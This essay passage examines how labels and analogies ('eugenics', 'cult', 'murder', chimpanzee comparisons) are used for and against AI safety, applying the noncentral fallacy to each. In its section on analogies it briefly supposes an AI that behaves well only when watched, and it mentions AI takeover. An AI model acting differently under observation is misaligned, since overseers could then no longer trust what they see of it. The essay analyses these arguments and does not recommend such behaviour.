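Gebru and Torres conclude that the thinking behind AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They add that the racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism of those eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the systems it builds harm marginalized groups as a result.

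They criticize the movement to build AGI, and they include AI safety because they count the people who fear AGI as part of that movement. Torres says that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, imagine the same utopia as doomers and differ from them mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Other statements of the charge go further. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some critics trace all concerns about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, to eugenics. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids".

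### The argument from descent

The biologist Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres trace a line from him to the Extropians of the late 1980s, and from them to Yudkowsky, LessWrong and the longtermists. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she was surprised by how direct the link was.

Even if this history is accurate, an idea is not evil merely because it descends from evil ones. Galton also developed the statistical concept of correlation, and two other eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, built much of modern statistics. Drug trials rely on this work, so they are tied to eugenics at least as closely as LessWrong is, yet people don't think worse of them for it. In the argument over religious origins, Moynihan likewise accepted that an idea can be sound whatever its source.

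The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection in *Against TESCREALISM*, arguing that if influence is enough to pass on guilt, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather is a eugenicist. The blogger also disputes the history, tracing effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, none of whom the blogger considers a eugenicist. The political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, yet few people would reject his theory of justice for that reason.

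A movement's intellectual origins can still be a reason to examine it more closely. If it took its idea of intelligence from people who ranked races by intelligence, it may have kept some of that ranking too. But once critics have examined what the movement actually believes, they can judge those beliefs directly and no longer need to rely on its origins.

Torres also claims that transhumanism, whatever its ancestry, is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics". The first wave of eugenicists tried to change populations over generations by influencing who had children. The second wave, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, hopes to change people directly through technology.

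That is true on a loose definition, but the word "liberal" marks the absence of state coercion, which is much of what people hate about the older kind. Calling transhumanism eugenics and saying no more would repeat Alexander's example. Torres adds that there are good arguments that a liberal program would end up restricting freedom in practice, a prediction that people can check.

Even the loose definition does not cover AI safety. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a bioweapon isn't trying to improve human heredity. A critic who calls that work eugenics has to rely on its ties to transhumanists, so the mistake is closer to guilt by association than to the noncentral fallacy.

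One idea connects AI safety and eugenics more closely. According to Torres, Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in terms of transhumanism, and Globaia lists becoming posthuman among the things longtermists consider central to humanity's potential. On a definition like that, a future in which people live long and happy lives but never become posthuman might count as a catastrophe. Many people would find this repellent, and they can say so without mentioning Galton. But it gives them no reason to think that AI is safe, because someone who wants humanity to stay as it is also has good reason to worry about extinction.

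### The argument from grouping

Bentham's Bulldog compares the acronym to "Demotism", a word that some opponents of democracy use for every ideology based on rule by the people. These include fascism and communism, whose regimes killed enormous numbers of people, so democracy looks dangerous by association. A critic can always make up a set that contains both the target and something terrible. The blogger calls arguments of this form "some of the worst arguments ever", which seems to echo Alexander, but does not name the noncentral fallacy. Brennan and Vilaça, whose replies come below, do not name it either.

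This works against anyone who argues from the grouping alone. It works less well if the members of the group have something important in common, as Torres believes they do. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym read this*, a defense of the term on LessWrong, claims that all "TESCREALists" want more or less the same future, a posthuman paradise among the stars that superintelligence will bring about. A reader asked why not call them posthumanists, which would at least tell people what the criticism was. The answer was that academics already use that word for something else. That is a fair reason to avoid the word, but a short description such as "people who want posthumans to settle the universe" would do just as well, and would make it easy to see who does not belong. One example, which Bentham's Bulldog mentions, is Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering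 and strongly opposes colonizing space.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that "TESCREAL" is a useful concept up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, but both assume that AI will decide much of the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties agree on, such as voting and equality before the law, and would need a name for it, like "liberal democracy". Outsiders to Silicon Valley may need a similar name for assumptions that insiders no longer notice.

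Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it. An effective altruist may well find the arguments about AI convincing yet reject transhumanism. Torres's own position shows how separable such views are. Torres left longtermism because they came to think it harmful, yet they support a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is very similar to what Yudkowsky wants.

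In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to a later article by Torres, Vilaça (2026) says that the bundle involves the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of individual members is true of the whole class. But to get from Bostrom's views to a conclusion about an AI safety researcher who has never read him, a critic has to infer from some members to the bundle and then from the bundle to another member. The second step is the fallacy of division, and it is probably the more damaging error.

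Vilaça also complains that Torres applies the word "eugenics" to whatever they want to criticize, including his own work. He and a co-author had written that if human extinction were imminent and unavoidable, it would be better to create silicon-based successors that preserved some human value than to do nothing. Torres cited the paper as exploring "digital eugenics", and had written elsewhere that digital eugenicists want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça's paper does not propose that. Although he is defending his own work, his objection is sound, because the label fits the paper only under a broader definition than the one that makes it alarming.

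Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, worry that condemning these ideas wholesale has discouraged people from thinking about humanity's future when new technologies make it urgent to do so.

### Attitudes and present harms

Gebru and Torres's claims about the present are different, because ranking people by race or supposed worth was part of what made eugenics evil. If AI safety researchers do this today, they share a morally relevant feature with eugenicists, and saying that they are not typical eugenicists would be no defense. Whether these claims are true depends on the evidence.

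Some of the evidence for the charge is ugly. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and other members worried that the press would call the movement racist or neo-Nazi. Bostrom apologized in 2023 for a message he wrote around that time. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that gave people points only for an IQ above 120 and took points away for an IQ of 100. Torres also cites Singer's 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defends infanticide for some disabled babies. Singer's defense is the example closest to historical eugenics, since it involves killing.

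It is less clear how much of this applies to AI safety. Singer is a moral philosopher whose ideas inspired effective altruism, and people who work on AI safety need not share his views on infants. The mailing list is 30 years old. Torres says that once you look for such attitudes they "sort of pop up everywhere", but a search for shocking statements among many thousands of people will nearly always find some. A survey comparing AI safety researchers with other computer scientists on race and disability would be much better evidence.

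The harms that Gebru and Torres describe are better documented than the eugenic attitudes they allege. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, work that left them "mentally scarred". The work had some connection to safety, because OpenAI wanted the labels for filters that would keep such material out of its products. But a company that wants to save money will pay low wages whatever its founders think of eugenics, so the wages alone do not show that eugenic attitudes are the cause.

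In *Whose Safety?*, a more systematic study from November 2026, Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, only eight mentioned race, six of them in passing, and none named Black communities. They accept Gebru and Torres's history and argue that the omission is "not an accident" but a result of the field's intellectual roots.

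The classification explains some of the gap. It assigned most work on social bias in language models to "ethics" and not "safety", and Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes part of the result true by construction. They also read only titles and abstracts. Few safety papers, only 246, mention harm to any group of people, since many study the inner workings of models. If all eight safety papers that mention race are among those 246, they make up about 3%. If all the ethics papers that focus on race are among the 3,286 that mention harm to people, they make up about 8%. So the gap is smaller than in the raw count, but it doesn't disappear.

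Several papers showed that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make language models behave better, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers published this work as ethics, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in terms of safety. If people who build safety measures don't read this research, they are likely to keep harming the same people. This is a good criticism of AI safety, and it doesn't require proving a link to eugenics.

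Neglecting discrimination is also different from ranking races. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Tegmark was comparing dangers. According to *Views on AI aren't binary*, some critics reply that this comparison comes easily to elites, who are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. That may explain why some people worry more about extinction than discrimination, but whether extinction is likely is a separate question.

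### Voluntary genetic selection

Some people in these circles do favor genetic selection, which is a further answer to Gebru and Torres's critics. A commenter on *Against TESCREALISM* asked what was wrong with "positive, voluntaryist eugenics". *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly everyone already accepts eugenics, because laws against incest aim partly to prevent the birth of children with serious disabilities. Its example is a German brother and sister who had four children together. Three had severe health problems, and the state placed them with foster families.

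The example is less reassuring than the post's title suggests. The German state used force, and in that respect the case resembles the eugenics people fear more than a couple's free choice among embryos does. Incest laws also have other purposes, such as preventing abuse within families.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, considers embryo selection as one possible route to greater intelligence. He assumes that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

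1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

Bostrom is mostly forecasting here, and he thinks machines have far more potential than biology. He also foresees that some governments might encourage selection, and some might even favor traits such as obedience. Critics of liberal eugenics fear the same thing.

Voluntary embryo selection involves no sterilization and, unless an embryo counts as a person, no killing. It could still become coercive if insurers, doctors or other parents pressured people to use it, even if no law required it. That would be far less coercive than California's program, but it is the kind of pressure Torres has in mind.

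The objection to ranking is harder to dismiss. Parents who choose an embryo for its predicted health or intelligence are ranking possible children, and disability-rights advocates argue that the ranking carries over to actual people. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch objected that parents who reject a fetus or embryo because of one trait let that trait stand for the whole person it might become. Other advocates add that much of the hardship of disability comes from how society treats disabled people, and that governments may spend less on ramps and schools as fewer disabled children are born.

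Defenders reply that women take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and that nobody thinks this insults people who have it. The cases aren't quite alike, because a vitamin protects a particular child, whereas embryo selection decides which child will exist. Still, many parents surely choose a healthy embryo without looking down on anyone. The worry about shrinking public support is stronger because it doesn't depend on what parents think, and researchers could test it by studying how services change where screening is common.

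Someone might accept all this and still want to keep the taboo on eugenics as a Schelling fence. One speaker in Alexander's later dialogue *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* takes this position, arguing that banning eugenics is easy because society has already done it, while undoing the ban would do much harm and bring few benefits. The other speaker, Beroe, objects that nobody can know the benefits are few if they refuse to discuss them, and suggests that higher IQs might lift poor countries out of poverty. That suggestion is speculative, since it depends on disputed claims about what makes countries rich. But the ban does little harm only if "eugenics" has a narrow meaning. If the word covers curing genetic diseases, as in the slogan from 2012, the ban would harm sick people.

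## When the accusation is turned round

When Alexander published the post under the name Yvain, one reader registered a web domain named after the worst argument in the world and pointed it to the post. The reader expected opponents to say "you just made that up" and wanted a page to show them. Another reader doubted that a domain would convince anyone that their argument was wrong. Within days of publication, people were planning to use the name itself as a label.

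A longer critique on LessWrong explains that this is a problem because every category has central and marginal members. If an argument fails whenever its subject is a marginal member, nearly every argument that uses an abstract word fails, because someone can always find a more typical case. The critic did not trust himself to use the idea fairly against arguments he already disliked, and thought Alexander's idea was more useful for attacking other people's arguments than for defending against bad ones.

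A commenter replied that naming the fallacy doesn't refute an argument, but only suggests which word to unpack first. If the argument still makes sense without the word, nothing was wrong with it. If it doesn't, it had depended on nobody examining the word. The critic then asked how many readers would do this and how many would just use the name to attack their opponents. The little evidence available is not encouraging. Carlos Orsi, in *A murder of fallacies* (2026), writes that many university teachers say training students to hunt for fallacies did nothing to make them more rational.

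The word "fallacy" makes things worse. Under *Revisiting Non-centrality*, a commenter asked whether Yvain was committing the noncentral fallacy by calling it a fallacy. The question was partly a joke, but the noncentral fallacy does differ from a typical fallacy, which is defective whatever its subject. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is a bad inference about any street, but "X is a Y, and Ys are bad" can be a good argument or a terrible one, depending on facts about X. Someone who just calls it a fallacy is relying on the bad reputation of arguments that can be rejected without checking such facts.

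### What an accuser has to show

*Defending the non-central fallacy* has a good example of someone using the accusation to dodge criticism. Anthropologists tell a tribe that throwing people into lava after every eclipse is ritual sacrifice and is barbaric. The chief answers that Western critics are always committing the noncentral fallacy. He says that unjust sacrifice is what other tribes do for false gods, and that his gods are real.

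The difference the chief names doesn't answer the objection. People find ritual sacrifice horrible because the victims want to live, and his victims do too. If the sacrifices really did stop his gods from burning the whole island, that would be a benefit to weigh, but he would have to prove it.

An accuser therefore has to name a feature that earned the category its reputation, and show both that the case at hand lacks it and that the argument depended on it. A commenter on *Defending the non-central fallacy* noted that the argument against animal farming as cruelty holds up under this scrutiny, which merely moves the discussion to how much protection from suffering animals deserve.

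People who defend AI safety can easily forget the second requirement. Most rationalists don't isolate anyone from their families, which is a good answer to someone who relies on the picture of a typical cult. But Briggs's argument is about failed prophecies, and it doesn't depend on whether rationalists isolate people.

The fallacy is also much easier to notice in other people's arguments. One reader challenged Yvain to replace his conservative examples with weak arguments from his own side. Yvain replied that, by his count, the post already criticized four right-wing arguments and three left-wing ones. A balanced list helps, but readers can still remember only the half they like. A better safeguard is to look for the fallacy in the arguments of one's allies, and it isn't hard to find there in the debate about AI.

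### Cults on every side

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller warns that AI could cause human extinction. In a speech to a conservative audience, he described a "trendy millenarian cult" whose members expect superintelligence to meet all their material, social and spiritual needs. He called this the "common denominator" among millions of tech workers, AI developers, venture capitalists, rationalists and accelerationists.

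A millenarian movement expects a sudden and total change that will bring an age of plenty. Some people who build AI expect that, so the label fits them on a loose definition, though it doesn't fit an engineer who thinks of AI as a product and values the salary. Such movements have a bad reputation because followers have given up jobs and savings for a change that didn't come on the predicted date. Miller's description includes neither that nor any of the things people fear in cults.

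His argument is better without the label: "Some people building AI expect paradise from it, and they are willing to risk everyone's life to get there." This is a more serious charge than running a cult, because cults mostly harm their members, while everyone would bear this risk. Supporting it would take evidence about how many developers think this way and whether the belief drives them more than money or competition does.

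A rationalist asked Miller why he had included rationalists, many of whom, including Yudkowsky, oppose building superintelligence. Miller replied that he considers himself a rationalist in many ways and had meant "overlap, not total agreement". He said that many rationalists had done central work on the dangers, while others had taken jobs at AI companies or come to see humanity as a disposable stepping stone. This position is reasonable but much weaker than what he told his audience. A common denominator is something everyone in a group shares, so listeners would have had no reason to exempt the rationalists who agree with him.

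The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), calls both sides cults, one that worships progress and one that is terrified of godlike machines. As evidence about the first, he cites Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which contains "we believe" 113 times and a list of "patron saints". These are features of style, and many corporate mission statements repeat "we believe" nearly as often. Farrell's main complaint, which could be true even if neither side resembled a cult, is that the quarrel pushes practical questions aside. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, he writes, extinction and AI's great promise filled the main event, while other topics went to a sideshow called the "AI Fringe".

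Andreessen calls the doomers a cult, Miller calls the developers a cult, and Farrell calls both groups cults. Since people apply the word to opposite beliefs, it can't help anyone choose between them.

### Slowing AI as murder

Andreessen's manifesto also contains an argument similar to Alexander's murder examples. Farrell reports Andreessen's claim that efforts to slow AI "will cost human lives" and so amount to "murder". The reasoning is that AI would have cured diseases and prevented accidents, so whoever delays it is responsible for the people who die in the meantime.

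The label is true only if murder means causing preventable deaths. Few people use the word that way. By that definition, a regulator who takes an extra year to approve a good drug is a murderer, and so is a voter who opposes a lower speed limit.

Deaths attributed to an AI moratorium resemble a Manson murder in some ways but not others. People who die for lack of a cure want to live, and they have plans and grieving families, so the worst features of murder are present. But nobody intends their deaths, and a moratorium doesn't make people fear for their safety at home. Attributing these deaths to a moratorium also depends on a forecast of what AI would have cured and when, whereas a murderer has certainly caused the victim's death.

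People who want to slow AI think the benefit would be a lower risk of extinction, and anyone who thinks they are wrong has to address that. Without the label, the argument against them is that delay will lead to deaths and will not reduce the danger enough to justify them. This is a serious argument, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year delay in AI costs 1% as many lives, or 600,000. If one counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

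600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075%

or about 1 in 13,000. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths that year, the figure rises to 0.375%, or about 1 in 270. The 1% and the 50% are both invented. The sum also leaves out future generations, which would favor delay, and the possibility that a pause by careful companies lets careless ones take the lead, which would count against it. Still, someone who thinks a year's delay would cut the risk by a whole percentage point should want the delay even on the higher figure, and someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should not. Their disagreement is about the size of the risk and what a delay would do to it, and calling either of them a murderer doesn't bring them closer to an answer.

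The same loose definition works against Andreessen. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone could call investing in it murder, since the investment would cause preventable deaths. And if people who warn of an apocalypse are responsible for violence, as Andreessen claimed after the attack on Altman's house, then people who say AI's critics are committing murder might be too, because stopping a murderer seems to be one of the strongest justifications for force.

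### Analogies

Comparisons, like labels, can give AI the reputation of something else. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the essay on unfalsifiable stories of doom, collected ten comparisons people had used to describe the dangers of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building it was a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Hinton compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, in which everyone loses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it is out. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, passed on a comparison from an art podcast between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear off your face as an adult.

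Barnett accepts that such analogies can explain an idea, but he objects that people treat them as evidence and choose them for the feeling they give. He asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". Some researchers argue that an AI may not want what its training rewarded, because evolution "trained" humans to have as many descendants as possible, yet humans use contraception. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to what a person learns within one lifetime, which is less alarming. He says an analogy can support a forecast only if someone looks for all the relevant cases and counts how they turned out, including those that don't support the forecast.

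A category label can be literally true under some definition, as "criminal" was of King, whereas an analogy is only a claim that two things are alike in some way. Nobody thinks that AI is literally a chimpanzee. But both can lead to the same error, in which the listener applies a feature or a feeling from the familiar case to the new one without checking that the new one has whatever justified it.

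Several of Barnett's commenters defended analogies. One said that nobody can study superintelligent AI directly because it doesn't exist yet, and that Barnett's own forecast, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, was just a more elaborate form of reasoning by analogy. Another said that most people need something concrete, and suggested always giving a rival analogy as well and explaining why one's own is closer. A third thought that analogies quickly show where two people's ideas of AI differ.

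The commenter who wanted rival analogies also defended the chimpanzee analogy, as a reminder that upbringing isn't everything, because many people assume that an AI will turn out well if its makers bring it up well, like a child. Barnett agreed that the analogy shows misbehavior is possible, but saw no reason to think it shows misbehavior is likely.

He is right about that, but the golden retriever doesn't settle the matter either. A pet chimpanzee is dangerous because it is strong and has instincts that its owner did not choose and cannot train away. The dog is a closer comparison in that breeders have selected dogs for friendliness over many generations, much as AI companies select their models for helpfulness. But breeders and companies can select only for behavior they observe, and a dog isn't clever enough to behave well only when someone is watching. Neither animal helps much with the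 important question of whether an AI might do so.

Cotra herself gave a good example of how to reject an analogy. Some people think of AI as a tool like Google Maps, which has never spun out of control. She answered that people designed Google Maps and wrote its code to do what they wanted, whereas nobody produces modern AI that way. This specific difference bears on whether the makers know what they have made. Barnett agreed, and asked only that people judge the chimpanzee analogy as strictly. He added that the tool comparison was a weak version of the case for optimism and that the more thoughtful optimists don't use it.

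Comparisons meant to reassure people about AI need the same scrutiny. Daniel Lemire, in *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone vague and unfalsifiable, and reminds readers of the Year-2000 bug, when many people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Few serious failures followed, but programmers had spent years fixing the software. Anyone who makes this comparison therefore has to say whether it shows that the fear was exaggerated or that people who take a warning seriously can prevent the harm.

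Barnett hasn't entirely followed his own advice. His 2025 essay with Erdil and Besiroglu compares suspicion of friendly AI to suspicion of a coworker who brings in cookies. People trust the coworker because they have long experience of coworkers, almost none of whom are poisoners. Nobody has such experience of superintelligent AI, so the comparison assumes some of what it is supposed to support. Barnett also wrote *Defending the non-central fallacy*, where he defended calling farming cruelty because the speaker could name the shared feature, suffering. That is consistent with his objection to the chimpanzee comparison, since he thinks nobody has shown what the chimpanzee shares with AI.

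### The central fallacy

The central fallacy is the converse of Alexander's noncentral fallacy. Someone committing it would excuse Al Capone because Martin Luther King was also a criminal, and a good man. The LessWrong writer who named the fallacy says it is especially common in discussions of AI and gives three examples, which fit the definition to varying degrees.

"Why worry about steering AI when people lose control of their cars every day?" The writer answers that crashes happen on a tiny minority of drives and harm a handful of people at most, whereas losing control of AI could harm everyone. Societies also spend a great deal on driving tests, insurance and police to keep crashes rare. This is a good reply, but the argument it answers isn't an example of the noncentral fallacy, because a skidding car is a very typical case of losing control of a machine and nobody thinks crashes are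 fine. The argument is wrong because it ignores the difference in scale between a car crash and losing control of AI.

The argument that "AI might lead to permanent totalitarian rule, but billions of people already live under dictatorships" doesn't fit the noncentral fallacy, because existing dictatorships are typical dictatorships and aren't harmless. It is closer to whataboutism, which answers one evil by mentioning another. Another commenter had noticed the same pattern in an acquaintance who said that AI might kill everyone, but that humans commit genocide too. The writer again replies by pointing out what the existing cases lack. Dictators such as Ceaușescu and Marcos fell, and even in North Korea people can keep their thoughts to themselves, while a regime with superhuman AI might read minds and never fall. The mind-reading is speculative, but the point about permanence doesn't depend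 on it.

The claim "We already lost control when we took up farming" fits the fallacy best. If "losing control" means that no person or group can change where society is going, an AI takeover is a clear case and the rise of farming is a marginal one that most people are glad of. The writer says that farming merely created incentives that are very hard to escape, and that a great power could still escape many such incentives with enough political capital. That seems too optimistic for farming, which no government could abolish without starving most of its people. A better answer is that farmers still make decisions and can change how they farm, whereas after an AI takeover, people might agree unanimously on something and still be unable to do it.

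A plainer example is the argument that chess programs are superhuman AI and have never hurt anyone, so superhuman AI is safe. But chess programs can only play chess, while people who fear superhuman AI are thinking of systems that could outdo humans at nearly everything.

The same sentence can be a fair reply in one argument and a central fallacy in another. If someone calls the whole rationalist community a cult because it has odd beliefs and group houses, it is reasonable to answer, "By your definition a monastery is a cult, and monasteries are harmless." The same answer would be a bad defense of Black Lotus, where the complaint was that the leader manipulated his followers.

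### How to answer a label

The safest first response is usually a question, such as "Which part of being a cult do you mean?", which prompts the other person to name a feature without committing anyone to a position. One LessWrong commenter suggests not naming the fallacy and instead asking why being murder makes something evil. If the answer is "because it kills someone who wants to live", the conversation has already improved. If it is "because it's murder", the audience can see that the person has given no further reason.

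When a label is literally true, it is best to concede it and explain how the case differs from typical ones. A commenter on *Defending the non-central fallacy* imagines one person saying that King was a criminal. The other agrees that this is normally bad, but says that he broke unjust laws for a very important purpose. The first accepts this and still worries that honoring lawbreakers will weaken respect for the law. This is a real disagreement, which a flat denial that King was a criminal would have kept hidden. Another commenter points out that if criminals can't have statues, neither can the American founders, who were traitors to the government they rebelled against. A critic who wants to keep the founders' statues needs a better objection to King's.

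In the same way, someone who defends AI safety can admit that a few groups around the rationalist community were abusive and that the field has neglected harms to Black people. Those parts of the charges were accurate, and denying them would make the rest of the defense less believable.

A label is worth disputing when it is false on any ordinary definition, as when someone calls testing a chatbot for bioweapons knowledge "eugenics", or when the speaker uses it to assume what they ought to prove, as in calling a slowdown of AI "murder". It is also worth disputing when a law or a funder's rule attaches consequences to the word. Otherwise, arguing about definitions mostly helps the accuser, because the audience keeps hearing the word. A commenter on *Revisiting Non-centrality* pointed out that one can always explain why the case is different without mentioning any fallacy.

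A short debate is harder, because a concession takes one second and the explanation takes thirty. The flat denial that Alexander allowed may then be the least bad choice, though he counted it among the "Dark Arts" that people should give up when they have time to be clear. An opponent who has the dictionary definition ready can make that denial look dishonest. The speaker can often skip both the concession and the denial and start with the feature: "Cults cut people off from anyone who disagrees with them. We pay people to criticize us." This takes five seconds, but it works only if the feature really is missing, so a member of Leverage Research could not have said it safely.

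In the fall of 2026, Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, to a public debate about it. Pinker replied that such debates seemed confrontational and unlikely to find the truth. Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He said he had proposed the debate as a substitute for a duel, which California law doesn't allow, because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable". He then answered in writing, which gives readers time to ask what Pinker is supposed to have done that was dishonorable.
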